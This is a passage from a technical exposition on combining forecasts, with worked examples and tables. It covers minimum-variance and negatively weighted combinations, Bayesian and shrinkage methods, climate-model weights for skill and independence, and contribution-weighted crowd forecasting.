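w = V⁻¹ι / (ι′V⁻¹ι), with MSE_c = λ = 1 / (ι′V⁻¹ι)

Each entry of Vw is the covariance between one model's error and the combined error. At the best weights, all these covariances are equal. If one model's covariance were lower than the rest, moving a little weight to that model would reduce the MSE.

The matrix form of the decomposition, w′S − ½w′Dw, has the same minimum. For unbiased models, each disagreement D_ij equals S_i + S_j − 2V_ij, so ½w′Dw equals w′S − w′Vw, and subtracting it from w′S leaves w′Vw. If the models are biased, the same algebra holds with average products of errors in place of covariances. The forecaster can also remove the bias with a constant, as Elliott does.

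In the three-model example, A and B have the same MSE and the same correlation with C, so they get the same weight a, and C gets weight c. The covariance between A and B is 0.95, and between C and either of them it is 0.2 × √1.5 = 0.245. The condition becomes

1.95a + 0.245c = λ
0.490a + 1.5c = λ

Subtracting one line from the other gives c = 1.163a. Since 2a + c = 1, the weights are 0.316, 0.316 and 0.368, the same weights that stacking gives. The MSE is 0.7065, barely below the 0.7089 for equal weights.

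Elliott explains why the gain is so small. Equal weights are optimal if and only if every row of V has the same sum. Here the row sums are 2.195 each for A and B and 1.990 for C, because C's larger errors almost offset the benefit of its low correlation with A and B. Many different matrices have equal row sums, so equal weights can be close to optimal even when the models differ a lot in accuracy and correlation.

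In practice a forecaster estimates V from past errors and puts it in the formula. Elliott notes that regressing past outcomes on past forecasts, with coefficients forced to sum to one, produces the same weights. Neither calculation uses the order of the errors. According to *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, the combined errors in Bates and Granger's own example can be strongly correlated from one period to the next. Adding a fraction of the last combined error to the next forecast corrects for this, and often improves accuracy more than combining the forecasts did. If the last combined forecast was 0.5 too low and the fraction is 0.4, the forecaster raises the next one by 0.2.

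### When a weight turns negative

The formula can produce negative weights. With two models, one weight is negative when the error correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. In terms of the decomposition, this happens when the difference between the two MSEs is larger than the mean squared disagreement.

In the earlier example, the two models have MSEs of 1.0 and 4.0 and an error correlation of 0.6, and no average with non-negative weights beats the better model. The ratio of their error standard deviations, 0.5, is less than the correlation, so the weaker model gets a negative weight, −0.077, and the better one gets 1.077. The MSE falls slightly, from 1.0 to 0.985.

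Radchenko, Vasnev and Wang (2023), in *Too similar to combine?*, explain why giving a forecast a negative weight can help. Non-negative weights keep the combined forecast between the lowest and highest individual forecasts. But when two models usually miss in the same direction and the weaker one misses by more, the outcome tends to lie outside that range, beyond the better forecast. If the better model predicts 2.0 and the weaker one 1.0, the weights above give 2.077. The weaker forecast indicates which way to correct the better one and by how much. If it were just the better forecast plus random noise, it would contain no such information, and its best weight would be zero.

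The theoretical gains can be large. Radchenko and colleagues give an example with three models whose MSEs are 1, 3 and 5 and whose error correlations are all 0.9. The best weights are about 1.6, −0.2 and −0.4, and they reduce the MSE to 0.46. Without negative weights, the lowest possible MSE is 1.0. In real panels, it is also common for all the forecasts to miss in the same direction. In the European Central Bank's (ECB) Survey of Professional Forecasters, real GDP growth fell outside the range of all one-year-ahead forecasts in 83% of periods, compared with 43% for inflation and 37% for unemployment.

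Negative weights can arise even without any correlation, if current information suggests that both models are off in the same direction. Suppose model 1 is likely to be 3 points too low and model 2 is likely to be 1 point too low, and their remaining errors are uncorrelated, each with a variance of 1. The best weight on model 1 is then −1/6, which gives an MSE of 1.83, compared with 2.0 for model 2 alone. But a forecaster who can predict the biases would do much better by correcting them directly and then averaging the forecasts, which gives an MSE of 0.5.

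### The case for forbidding them

Negative weights appear where the weights are hardest to estimate. Suppose the true correlation between C's errors and those of A and B is 0.8, which is more typical of economic forecasters than 0.2. C's best weight is then −0.009, so C hardly matters, and the best possible MSE is 0.975. With twenty independent quarters of data, 95% of estimates of this correlation would fall between about 0.55 and 0.92. Someone who estimated 0.9 for both pairs would calculate weights of 0.735 for A, 0.735 for B and −0.471 for C. The combined forecast would have a true MSE of 1.085, which is worse than equal weights (1.035) and worse than A alone. Averaging A and B and ignoring C would have given 0.975.

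Swings of this size occur with real data. *Forecast Combination with Multiple Models and Expert Correlations* (Soule, 2019) describes a study by Kang that used the previous 20 periods to estimate weights for four forecasts of US GNP growth. One forecast's weight could change by as much as 1.0 from one period to the next.

Radchenko and colleagues give a formula for the damage. If the estimated weight for one of two models is right on average and independent of the forecasts, noise in it adds

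variance of the estimated weight × mean squared disagreement

to the MSE. Near-copies therefore have unstable weights that do little harm. A and B disagree by only 0.10. If a sample happened to put their MSEs at 0.95 and 1.05, A's weight would jump from 0.5 to 1.0, but the true MSE would rise only from 0.975 to 1.0. The same noise in the weight of a model that disagrees strongly with the others would cost much more. A forecaster with limited data should worry less about dividing weight correctly among similar models than about the weight on the unusual one.

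Forbidding negative weights limits the noise and has the same effect as adjusting V. The best non-negative weights for V equal the unrestricted weights for a version of V with some variances and covariances reduced, a result from portfolio theory that Zou, Vasnev and colleagues (2025) discuss in *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging*. For the models with MSEs of 1.0 and 4.0, the restriction is equivalent to lowering the covariance from 1.2 to 1.0 and the weaker model's MSE from 4.0 to 3.6, which makes that model's unrestricted weight exactly zero. This adjustment is an improvement if the high covariance was partly due to chance.

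Zou and colleagues also explain the assumptions behind the usual constraints on the weights. Weights that sum to one keep the combined forecast unbiased when every model is unbiased. Without this constraint, the combined error includes a fraction of the outcome itself, so a persistent series produces persistent errors. Requiring non-negative weights assumes that every model contributes something useful.

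Radchenko and colleagues used the ECB survey to test several restrictions. Their data ran from late 1999 to mid-2018, and they held back the last 16 quarters for scoring. The table gives each method's MSE divided by the MSE of equal weights, so values below 1 are improvements.

| Weights | Inflation, 1 year | GDP, 1 year | Unemployment, 1 year | Inflation, 2 years | GDP, 2 years | Unemployment, 2 years |
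|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 8.959 | 0.874 | 1.065 | 3.814 | 5.339 | 4.625 |
| Negative weights cut to zero afterwards | 1.021 | 0.972 | 0.914 | 1.026 | 0.968 | 0.804 |
| Best non-negative weights | 0.865 | 0.893 | 0.695 | 0.902 | 0.810 | 0.976 |
| Cap on total absolute weight, set from past data | 0.865 | 0.884 | 0.457 | 0.907 | 0.781 | 0.866 |

The unrestricted weights were extreme, ranging from about −30 to 25 for two-year GDP forecasts. Allowing only non-negative weights during estimation mostly worked better than estimating without restrictions and removing the negative ones afterwards. The cap in the last row allows some negative weights. It clearly helped for unemployment but made little difference for inflation.

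Radchenko and colleagues conclude that zero is an arbitrary lower limit for weights and that forecasters should tune it. In one of their simulations, the best weight was −0.29 and the forecaster estimated it from 30 observations. Raising negative weights to zero was worse than leaving them alone, and the best limit was −0.26. But the survey results rest on 16 quarters, and most of the improvement there came from the ban on negative weights itself. A ban is the safer default when the record is short. It also prevents a problem with probability forecasts, where a linear pool with a negative weight can give some outcomes a negative density.

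### Priors on the error covariance

Banning negative weights is a crude way to use prior knowledge. Bayesian methods instead combine the estimated covariances with a prior guess, giving the estimates more weight when there is more data.

Robert Winkler set out the basic model in 1981. The forecaster treats the models' forecasts as data about the outcome and assumes that their errors are jointly normal with mean zero and covariance matrix V. If the forecaster has no other information about the outcome, Bayes' theorem gives it a normal distribution centred on the minimum-variance combination, with variance 1/(ι′V⁻¹ι). The Bates and Granger weights are therefore also the Bayesian weights under these assumptions.

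When V is unknown, it needs a prior. The usual choice is the inverse-Wishart distribution, a standard distribution for covariance matrices, because updating it is simple:

V* = (ν₀V₀ + nV̂) / (ν₀ + n)

V₀ is the prior guess, ν₀ is the number of observations the guess counts as, and V̂ is the estimate from n actual observations. The forecaster puts V* into the formula for the weights. The resulting distribution for the outcome has heavier tails than a normal distribution because V remains uncertain.

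In 1986, Clemen and Winkler proposed a prior that treats the models as interchangeable, so equal weights are optimal before any data arrive. A prior has this property if its V₀ has the same variance for every model and the same covariance for every pair of models.

The forecaster who overestimated C's correlation with A and B could use a V₀ with variances of 1.167 and covariances of 1.052, the averages of the estimates. If V₀ counts for 20 observations, as many as there are in the data, the updated variance for C is (1.167 + 1.5)/2 = 1.333, and its covariance with A or B is (1.052 + 1.102)/2 = 1.077. Updating the other entries in the same way and recalculating the weights gives 0.579 for A, 0.579 for B and −0.157 for C. The true MSE falls from 1.085 to 0.986.

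According to Soule, researchers who tried such a prior on economic forecasts in 1986 found that it stabilised the covariance estimates and brought performance close to that of a simple average. This is mixed support for the prior, because a simple average doesn't require a covariance matrix.

*Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates* (Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf, 2026) extends the Bayesian approach to people's probability estimates for true-or-false propositions. In its model, an estimate depends on both the forecaster's skill and the question's difficulty, so forecasters who face the same hard question tend to give correlated estimates.

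### Shrinking the weights themselves

Diebold and Pauly (1990) applied the prior to the weights instead of the covariances. Their estimates are a compromise between the fitted weights ŵ_i and equal weights:

w_i = 1/K + s(ŵ_i − 1/K)

The forecaster uses the fitted weights when the shrinkage factor s is 1 and equal weights when it is 0. In the empirical Bayes methods, the data also determine how far to shrink the weights toward equality. Elliott points out that every model gets the same shrinkage factor, even if the record supports some weights much better than others.

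With s = 0.5, C's fitted weight of −0.471 becomes 0.333 + 0.5 × (−0.471 − 0.333) = −0.069, and A and B get 0.534 each. The MSE drops from 1.085 to 0.977, almost the best possible. But this example favors shrinkage, because the best weight on C lies between the fitted weight, which is too low, and the equal weight, which is too high. The next table adds the opposite mistake, an estimated correlation of 0.7 when the true correlation is 0.8.

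| Estimated correlation of C with A and B | Fitted weight on C | MSE, fitted weights | Weight on C after shrinking | MSE after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.471 | 1.085 | −0.069 | 0.977 |
| 0.7 | 0.155 | 0.989 | 0.244 | 1.008 |

Shrinking makes the second case slightly worse and the first much better. The average MSE over the two cases falls from 1.037 to 0.992. The gain comes from avoiding extreme weights, which increase the error most.

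However, shrinking towards equal weights can restore the double counting that using the covariances was meant to remove. If a list contains five near-copies of one model and a single different model, equal weights give the near-copies five sixths of the total. A forecaster who knows about the near-copies could instead shrink towards weights that are equal for each group of similar models.

### One correlation for every pair

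Ten models have 45 pairwise correlations, which are too many to estimate reliably from a short record. Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick (2024), in *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data*, replace them with a single common correlation but still let the models differ in accuracy. They derive an optimal form for the common correlation and provide Bayesian estimators of it.

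With one correlation ρ for all pairs, the minimum-variance weights no longer require a matrix inversion. Each weight is proportional to

(1/σ_i) × (1/σ_i − c Σ_j 1/σ_j), where c = ρ / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

At ρ = 0 these are the inverse-MSE weights. As ρ rises, weight moves towards the more accurate models, and the least accurate can get negative weights. When ρ is high, the models share much of their error. Averaging can't remove this shared error, so differences in accuracy matter more.

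The rule makes sense for panels in which every pair of experts is about equally correlated. Soule's 78 sets of quarterly economic forecasts, covering seven indicators in 15 countries, come fairly close to this, with a median correlation between pairs of experts often above 0.7. Soule, Grushka-Cockayne and Merrick found that the common-correlation rule outperformed the alternatives on macroeconomic and experimental forecasts with little history.

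The rule does badly when some models are near-copies and others are not. In the original example, where C's correlation with A and B is 0.2, the average correlation is 0.45. The rule then gives weights of 0.423, 0.423 and 0.155, for an MSE of 0.796, compared with 0.734 for inverse-MSE weights and 0.709 for equal weights. The average doesn't show that A and B are nearly identical, so the rule takes weight away from C, the one model that adds new information. The rule uses correlation to set how strongly the weights depend on accuracy, but it does not give any particular model more weight for being different.

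### Bayesian predictive synthesis

All the methods so far use a fixed covariance matrix, although models change and so do the relations between them. Bayesian predictive synthesis allows for this. The dynamic version, developed by McAlinn and West (2016), in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Synthesis in Time Series Forecasting*, works as follows in each period:

1. Each model j issues a density for the next outcome.
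2. The forecaster treats this density as the distribution of an unknown number x_j, which stands for the value model j would give if it could make an exact prediction.
3. A regression links these numbers to the outcome: y_t = θ_0t + Σ_j θ_jt x_jt + error.
4. Once the outcome is known, the forecaster updates the intercept θ_0t and the coefficients θ_jt. These follow a random walk, and a discount factor sets how quickly old evidence fades.

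The x_j are independent draws from the models' densities, so the dependence between models enters through the coefficients. The minimum-variance weights are a limiting case. Suppose each x_j equals the outcome plus an error, the errors have covariance matrix V, and the forecaster's own prior for the outcome has variance q. The coefficients are then

θ = qV⁻¹ι / (1 + q ι′V⁻¹ι)

For A, B and C with q = 4, this gives coefficients of 0.269, 0.269 and 0.313. They sum to 0.85, and the remaining 0.15 is the weight on the forecaster's own prior mean, which enters through the intercept. As q grows, meaning that the forecaster knows less beforehand, the coefficients approach 0.316, 0.316 and 0.368.

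Unlike ordinary weights, these coefficients can be negative and need not sum to one. The intercept can correct a bias that all the models share, which no weighted average can do. If the models issue normal densities with variances H_j, the combined variance for given coefficients is the regression's error variance plus Σ_j θ_j²H_j. A miss shared by all the models can therefore widen the combined distribution even if every model's density is narrow. McAlinn and West show that other choices of the function linking the x_j to the outcome reproduce Bayesian model averaging and optimal prediction pools.

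McAlinn and West applied the method to quarterly US inflation, where it improved forecast accuracy at several horizons. The coefficients also showed how the models' biases and interdependence changed over time. McAlinn and West recommend a separate synthesis for each horizon, because models that combine well for the next quarter may not do so for the next year.

This flexible method needs a lot of data because K models require K + 1 coefficients that all change over time, so the prior matters. *Dynamic Bayesian regression quantile synthesis for forecasting outlook-at-risk* (Kobayashi, Sugasawa and colleagues, 2026) starts its four models at a coefficient of 1/4 each, which again shrinks the weights towards equality. It applies the synthesis separately to 19 quantiles of US inflation, so a model can get more weight for the risk of high inflation than for the middle of the distribution. Over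 23 quarters from 2014 to 2019, the synthesis's one-quarter-ahead forecasts had the lowest cumulative CRPS for most of the period, both over the whole distribution and with extra emphasis on high inflation. With the emphasis on low inflation, they roughly tied with three of the individual models. Two of the four models ended up with coefficients that were negative or close to zero.

### Weights that depend on the outcome

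One model may describe ordinary outcomes well while another describes extremes better. A linear pool can account for this with outcome-dependent weights, which vary over the range of possible outcomes. Johnson and West (2025) gave each model a bell-shaped weight function that peaks where the model is most useful. Any weight left over goes to a broad baseline density.

Matano and Irie (2026), in *Outcome-dependent density combination by mixture Bayesian predictive synthesis*, show that bell-shaped weight functions are too restrictive, because the models' peak weights must sum to one. If one model is right for all negative outcomes and another for all positive ones, the ideal weights switch between 1 and 0 at an outcome of zero. Bell-shaped functions with equal peaks can't give either model a weight above one half.

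Narrowing the bell-shaped weight functions doesn't solve this. Suppose a model issues a normal density with a standard deviation of 1, and its weight function is centred on the same value with a width of 1. The model's overall weight is then 71% of its peak weight. Halving the width reduces this to 45%, and the difference goes to the baseline rather than to the other models. Matano and Irie prove that, in large samples, the estimated widths can grow without limit, in which case the weights become constant and the method becomes an ordinary linear pool. Their alternative is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive weights that sum to one and lets those weights switch sharply. They illustrate it with forecasts of cinema revenue, for which a human expert supplied quantiles as single numbers.

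### Panels with missing forecasters

Covariances also help when a forecaster does not respond. More than 130 forecasters have taken part in the ECB survey since it began, and many skip rounds or leave for years. The usual remedy is to drop the absent forecaster and rescale the remaining weights to sum to one. Johnson, Luciani and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation*, point out that this can make the combined forecast jump even when nothing about the economy has changed.

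Their solution keeps the missing forecast in the model as an unknown x_j and infers its distribution from the forecasts that did arrive. In the three-model example, if B is missing, rescaling the minimum-variance weights gives A a weight of 0.462 and C 0.538, with an MSE of 0.769. B is nearly a copy of A, so A's forecast is the best predictor of what B's would have been. Inferring B's forecast from the other two therefore moves 97.5% of B's weight to A and the rest to C. The new weights are 0.624 and 0.376, which are the best weights for A and C as a pair, and the MSE is 0.716.

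Johnson and colleagues tested the method on nearly 25 years of year-ahead inflation forecasts from the survey, using the 16 forecasters with the most complete records. It produced more accurate point forecasts than equal weights, and its probabilities matched the outcomes much better. The gains were largest when inflation was volatile and many forecasters were entering or leaving the survey. The main findings also held with 20 forecasters.

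## Weights that credit independence or contribution to the group

Minimum-variance weights require a record of each model's errors. Climate models that project temperatures for the 2090s have no such record, and volunteers on a forecasting website often answer too few of the same questions for anyone to estimate their error correlations. Researchers in both fields therefore use weights that directly reward being different. Climate researchers reduce a model's weight when other models resemble it, while those studying crowds weight each forecaster by comparing the group's score with and without that person.

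### Skill divided by a count of similar models

Research institutes around the world submit simulations to the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), and climate assessments have usually given every model the same weight. Many of the models share code, so a popular component counts several times. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017), in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence*, adapted an earlier method by Sanderson and co-authors and gave model i the weight

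w_i ∝ exp(−D_i²/σ_D²) / (1 + Σ_j≠i exp(−S_ij²/σ_S²))

before rescaling the weights to sum to one. D_i is the distance between model i's simulation of the past and the observations, and S_ij is the distance between the simulations of models i and j. Both are root-mean-square differences. With a single variable, D_i² is therefore the model's MSE over the historical period, and S_ij² is the mean squared disagreement that the ambiguity decomposition calls D_ij. With several variables, Knutti and colleagues rescale the distances and add them up.

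The numerator measures skill, and σ_D sets how fast it falls as a model's distance from the observations grows. It is 37% of its maximum at a distance of σ_D and 2% at twice that distance. The denominator counts the model itself plus any similar models, and σ_S sets how close two models must be to count as similar.

For two exact copies, S_ij is zero and exp(0) is 1, so if no other model is close, the denominator is 2 and each copy gets half the weight the model would get alone. Five copies get a fifth each, so their total weight stays the same. The sharing is less exact when models are only partly similar. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models by performance*, entered a second run of an existing model as if it were a new model. The original run's weight fell by almost half for MIROC6, which has no close relatives,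 but by only about 20% for MPI-ESM1-2-HR, because its relatives lost weight too.

Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, point out that the formula can be interpreted as Bayesian, with the independence term as the model's prior probability and the skill term as its likelihood. The independence term then resembles the dilution priors mentioned earlier, with closeness measured by the distance between simulations. Unlike the likelihood in BMA, the skill term uses an average error, so a longer record does not by itself concentrate the weights.

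For models A, B and C from the earlier example, the formula gives these weights:

| σ_D | σ_S | Weights on A, B, C | Combined MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.325, 0.325, 0.350 | 0.707 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.384, 0.384, 0.233 | 0.743 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.383, 0.383, 0.234 | 0.742 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.498, 0.498, 0.003 | 0.970 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 0.266, 0.266, 0.469 | 0.727 |

The first row nearly matches the minimum-variance weights, but a forecaster could not derive those scales from the formula. If σ_S is very small, A and B count as unrelated, and if it is very large, all three models count as copies of each other. Brunner and colleagues note that the independence term stops affecting the weights at both extremes. A small σ_D leaves C with almost no weight, while a large one removes the penalty for C's lower accuracy.

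### Choosing the scales

Sanderson and colleagues set the scales for the US Fourth National Climate Assessment, and *Model Weighting Strategy* (Sanderson and Wehner, 2017) is the official account of the method. To choose σ_S, they looked at models when they knew how they were related. They wanted the independence term to stay near 1 for a model with no obvious relatives and to be about 1/n for each of n close variants. Setting σ_S to 0.48 times the distance between the best model and the observations came close to this.

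Sanderson and colleagues chose σ_D using a perfect-model test, which treats one model's simulation as the truth. The test weights the other models by how well they match that simulation's past, then compares their weighted average with its future. They repeated this for every model, each time leaving out its near relatives because including them would have made the task too easy.

A σ_D of about 40% of the best model's distance from the observations gave the closest match to the past climate, but about 70% worked best for future temperature and rainfall, reducing the RMSE by 9–10% compared with equal weights. Below 80%, the "true" future fell outside the weighted models' 10–90% range too often, so the study used 80%. Choosing σ_D by past fit alone would have concentrated the weights far more.

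Knutti and colleagues set σ_D to 0.37 on their scale, the smallest value for which the 5–95% range contained the "true" future in about 90% of cases. When they kept only one model per institution, the smallest such value rose to 0.57, which would have made the projected ranges about 20% wider. Models closely related to the "true" model had made the scheme look more reliable than it was, although Knutti and colleagues think the larger value may be too cautious.

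### What the weights change

These are the weights for five of the models in the US assessment, scaled so that the average skill term is 1.

| Model | Skill term | Independence term | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| CESM1-CAM5 | 1.80 | 0.72 | 1.30 |
| MPI-ESM-P | 1.54 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
| INM-CM4 | 1.13 | 0.95 | 1.08 |
| FGOALS-g2 | 0.39 | 0.97 | 0.38 |
| MIROC-ESM | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

MPI-ESM-P simulates North America's past climate better than INM-CM4 does, but it gets about half as much weight because it has two close variants in the archive. The better models tended to have more relatives, so the terms for skill and independence partly cancelled and the final weights changed little. Under a high-emissions scenario, projected global warming by 2080–2100 fell from 3.9 to 3.7 °C. Cutting σ_D to 40% of the best model's distance lowered the projection to 3.45 °C, but at 10%, two models held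 90% of the weight and the projection rose to 4.1 °C.

The effect was larger for Arctic sea ice. Some models simulate almost no September ice today, and others simulate more in 2100 than satellites observe now. Under moderate emissions, Knutti and colleagues' weighted models project a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres. The unweighted models' range was too wide to support a conclusion.

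Brunner and colleagues applied the scheme to 33 newer models. Under high emissions, the weights lowered the average projection of end-of-century warming from 4.1 to 3.7 °C and narrowed the likely range by 13%. They tested the weights on 27 models from the previous generation, treating each in turn as the truth. A skill score based on the CRPS improved by 12% to 22% in the median case, depending on the scenario and period. The score got worse in about 15% of cases, by up to about 25%. *Climate Model Projections of 21st Century Global Warming* reports that a simpler version, which compares only the models' warming trends from 1970 to 2014, also did well in a similar test.

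These tests don't show how much the independence term adds. Brunner and colleagues also found gains with the skill term alone, but that test used a different set of "true" models, so the two results are not comparable. Perfect-model tests also can't detect an error shared by all the models, including the one treated as the truth. The better argument for the independence term is indirect and comes from a study cited in *Model dependence in multi-model climate ensembles* (Abramowitz, Herger and colleagues, 2019), in which choosing models by performance alone sometimes gave a less accurate average than choosing them at random.

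### When models agree because they are right

The distance S_ij measures disagreement between models, so the scheme cannot distinguish shared errors from shared successes. Abramowitz and colleagues argue that models should agree on processes that observations constrain tightly and be independent only in how they treat the rest. Two models can also produce the same output through different mechanisms.

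Suppose two unbiased models have unrelated errors. If each has an MSE of 1, their mean squared disagreement is 2, and with σ_S = 0.7 the similarity term is only 0.02. If both improve to an MSE of 0.1, the disagreement falls to 0.2 and the similarity term rises to 0.66. Each model then loses 40% of its weight for resembling the other, even though their errors are still unrelated.

Knutti and colleagues acknowledge this problem but reply that climate models are much further from the observations than duplicates are from each other. The scales in the US assessment support this reply, since two models as good as the best one, with unrelated errors, would have a similarity term below 0.001. The penalty would start to matter only if models became far more accurate and σ_S stayed the same. Output distance is also a fairly good indicator of shared code. When Brunner and colleagues grouped models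 by their simulated temperature and pressure, those with known common components always ended up together.

The Reliability Ensemble Average does the opposite and gives more weight to models that agree with the consensus. Cressie, Bertolacci and Zammit-Mangion (2021) note in *From Many to One* that it does not account for dependence between models, so a group of near-identical models can raise their own weights by forming the consensus. Huang, Hammerling and colleagues (2020) report in *Combining interdependent climate model outputs in CMIP5* that earlier research found such weights often did worse than equal ones.

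Huang and colleagues instead estimate a covariance matrix for the models within a larger Bayesian model, using the inverse-Wishart prior described in the previous section. For 2070–2100, their projection is about 0.8 °C below the simple average for central North America and about 0.5 °C above it for East Asia. The 90% intervals are 3 to 6 °C wide, so the choice of weights matters much less here than the remaining uncertainty.

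### Scoring the group without one forecaster

When outcomes are available, a forecaster's value to the group can be measured directly. Budescu and Chen (2014), in *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, do this in their contribution-weighted model:

1. Average everyone's probabilities for each past event, and score the average.
2. Leave out one forecaster, average the rest and score again.
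3. Subtract the second score from the first, and average the difference over all the events that this person answered. The result is the person's contribution.
4. Drop everyone whose contribution is not positive, and weight the others in proportion to their contributions.

For yes-or-no events, their score is 100 − 100(1 − p)², where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Higher scores are better, and a forecast of 50% always scores 75.

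Suppose Anna, Ben and Carla forecast three easy events and one hard one. Ben's forecasts are close to Anna's. The first two columns of numbers show the probability each person gave to the actual outcome.

| Forecaster | Each easy event | Hard event | Own score | Group score without them | Contribution | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.9 | 0.2 | 83.25 | 81.81 | +1.74 | 0.58 |
| Ben | 0.8 | 0.2 | 81.00 | 84.25 | −0.69 | 0 |
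| Carla | 0.5 | 0.6 | 77.25 | 82.31 | +1.24 | 0.42 |

The three together score 83.56. Ben has a better record than Carla, and he raises the group's score by 1.9 points on each of the three easy events. But he repeats Anna's mistake on the hard event, which lowers the group's score there by 8.4 points, more than he adds on all the easy events combined. Although Carla knows little about the easy events, she is the only one who favors the correct outcome on the hard one. With the new weights, the group scores 84.64 on these events.

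Part of Carla's contribution comes from caution rather than knowledge, so a positive contribution does not prove expertise. If she had answered 50% every time, her contribution would still have been slightly positive (+0.10), because she would have tempered the forecasts of two people who were confidently wrong.

### Tests on news events and the euro-area economy

Budescu and Chen first tested the method on forecasts that 1,233 volunteers had made on a public website about 104 events in politics, business and other fields. They used only the forecasts of the 420 people who had forecast at least ten events, and calculated the weights for each event from all the other events.

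| Method | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Positive contributors, weighted by contribution | 88.26 |
| Positive contributors, equal weights | 86.46 |
| All 420, equal weights | 83.73 |
| Best individual records, weighted by own score | 80.07 |
| All 420, weighted by own score | 77.35 |

About 60% of the gain over equal weights came from choosing which forecasters to include, and the rest came from weighting them. Weights based only on performance did worse than equal weights, so equal weights are the relevant benchmark. The gain was much smaller under a logarithmic score, where the method scored 87.17 against 86.18.

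A stricter test used 90 later events and only the outcomes known before each one. The contribution-weighted forecast scored 87.90, compared with 83.56 for equal weights, and did better on 71 of them. When Budescu and Chen calculated separate weights for each subject, the contribution-weighted forecast did worse on the 16 economic events, scoring 78.59 against 83.73.

A later test used professional forecasts from the ECB's survey, covering 52 quarters from 1999 to 2011. For inflation, the method scored 60.97 and equal weights scored 57.86. For GDP growth, the scores were 54.48 and 53.39, both worse than the 57.15 that anyone would get by spreading probability evenly over the seven possible ranges.

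Some of the inflation forecasters were useful despite poor records. Of the 76 who made at least ten forecasts, 15 scored below the 57.15 baseline on average but still had positive average contributions. Several did well in some years and badly in others, which Budescu and Chen interpret as a sign of expertise that applies only in certain conditions.

Small groups did well too. A plain average of the top six contributors scored 62.57 on inflation, compared with 61.62 when Budescu and Chen weighted the same six by contribution. Both versions did worse than an equally weighted average of everyone when the group had fewer than three people. Budescu and Chen found the best group size by trying every size on the same data, so a forecaster who fixed the size in advance should expect a smaller gain.

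Chen, Budescu and colleagues (2016) applied the method to a multiyear geopolitical forecasting tournament. According to slides from the Good Judgment Project, it works best when the crowd includes people with expertise from training or teamwork, and it still works when some forecasters are dishonest. The method's developers took part in this work, so it is not an independent replication.

### Why contributions can mislead as weights

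For squared error and K equally weighted models, the effect of leaving one out has an exact formula. Write c_j for the average product of model j's error and the combined error, and d_j for model j's mean squared distance from the combined forecast. Leaving out model j then raises the MSE by

2(MSE_c − c_j)/(K − 1) + d_j/(K − 1)²

In a large group the last term is tiny, so a model helps if c_j is below the combined MSE. This is closely related to the condition for minimum-variance weights, under which c_j is the same for every model. A positive contribution therefore suggests that a model should get more weight than it has now, but doesn't show how much more.

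Under the formula, contributions also shrink as the group grows. The average event in the website's original set had 127 forecasters, while the average later event had 39. The same forecast moves the average of 39 forecasts about three times as far as the average of 127, so people who answer less popular questions can have larger contributions, positive or negative.

In the three-model example, leaving out either A or B alone raises the MSE by 0.039, and leaving out C raises it by 0.266. Weights proportional to these increases would give C 78% of the total and an MSE of 1.036, which is worse than using A alone. Removing A or B has little effect because the other remains, but removing both would raise the MSE by 0.791. The optimal pool of stock-return models showed the same effect.

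Dropping models can do even more damage. Suppose the group consists of five exact copies of A, plus C. Equal weights overcount A's forecast, so leaving out any one copy lowers the MSE from 0.804 to 0.778. Every copy has a negative contribution, so the contribution rule drops all five and keeps only C, which raises the MSE to 1.5. The climate formula, with σ_D = 1 and σ_S = 0.7, gives the five copies a combined weight of 64% and C 36%, for an MSE of 0.717. A forecaster can avoid the mistake by dropping one model at a time and recalculating the contributions after each step.

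The contribution rule is better than the climate formula at rejecting a model that differs from the others because it is inaccurate. The hypothetical model from the first section disagrees with A and B as much as C does, but has an MSE of 5.0 and an error correlation of 0.89 with them. Including it in place of C at equal weights raises the MSE from 0.975 to 1.873, so its contribution is negative and its weight is zero. The climate formula gives it the same independence term as C and relies on the skill term to reduce its weight. It gets 1.6% of the weight with σ_D = 1, but 46% with σ_D = 10.

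The contribution rule can make this distinction because it uses outcomes for the quantity that the group is forecasting. Budescu and Chen wanted at least ten outcomes per person on the website to limit the role of luck. The climate formula needs only simulations and observations of the past, so it can weight forecasts of a future that nobody can check yet. But someone has to decide which past observations matter for that future, and Knutti and colleagues suggest going back to equal weights when nobody knows which ones do.

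## Weights from the disagreement among current forecasts

Forecasters can see how much models disagree as soon as the forecasts arrive, so they can use that disagreement to weight those same forecasts. Kang and colleagues train an algorithm on thousands of series to learn which models do well under which patterns of disagreement. In *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, Su, Guo and Zhang (2026) lower the weight of any forecast far from the average. Both methods still need past outcomes, the first to train the algorithm and the second to form a prior.

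### Learning weights from patterns of disagreement

Kang and colleagues started from *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), a method that learns from a large collection of series how to turn features of a series' history into weights for several forecasting models. It uses 42 features, such as the strength of the trend and of the seasonal pattern, and came second in the M4 competition, which had 100,000 series. But someone has to choose the features, and a short history gives poor estimates of them. Kang and colleagues replaced all 42 with the disagreement between the models' forecasts.

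For each pair of models they add up the squared differences between the two forecasts over all the steps ahead, h, and divide by the total for all pairs:

share_ij = Σ_h (f_ih − f_jh)² / Σ_pairs Σ_h (f_ih − f_jh)²

If three models predict 2.0, 2.1 and 4.0 one step ahead, the squared differences are 0.01, 4.00 and 3.61, and the shares are 0.001, 0.525 and 0.474. The method then works as follows:

1. For each series, set aside the last stretch of data, as long as the forecast horizon, and fit every model to the rest.
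2. Forecast the stretch set aside, and calculate the shares of disagreement for all pairs of models.
3. Compare the forecasts with the actual values to get each model's error.
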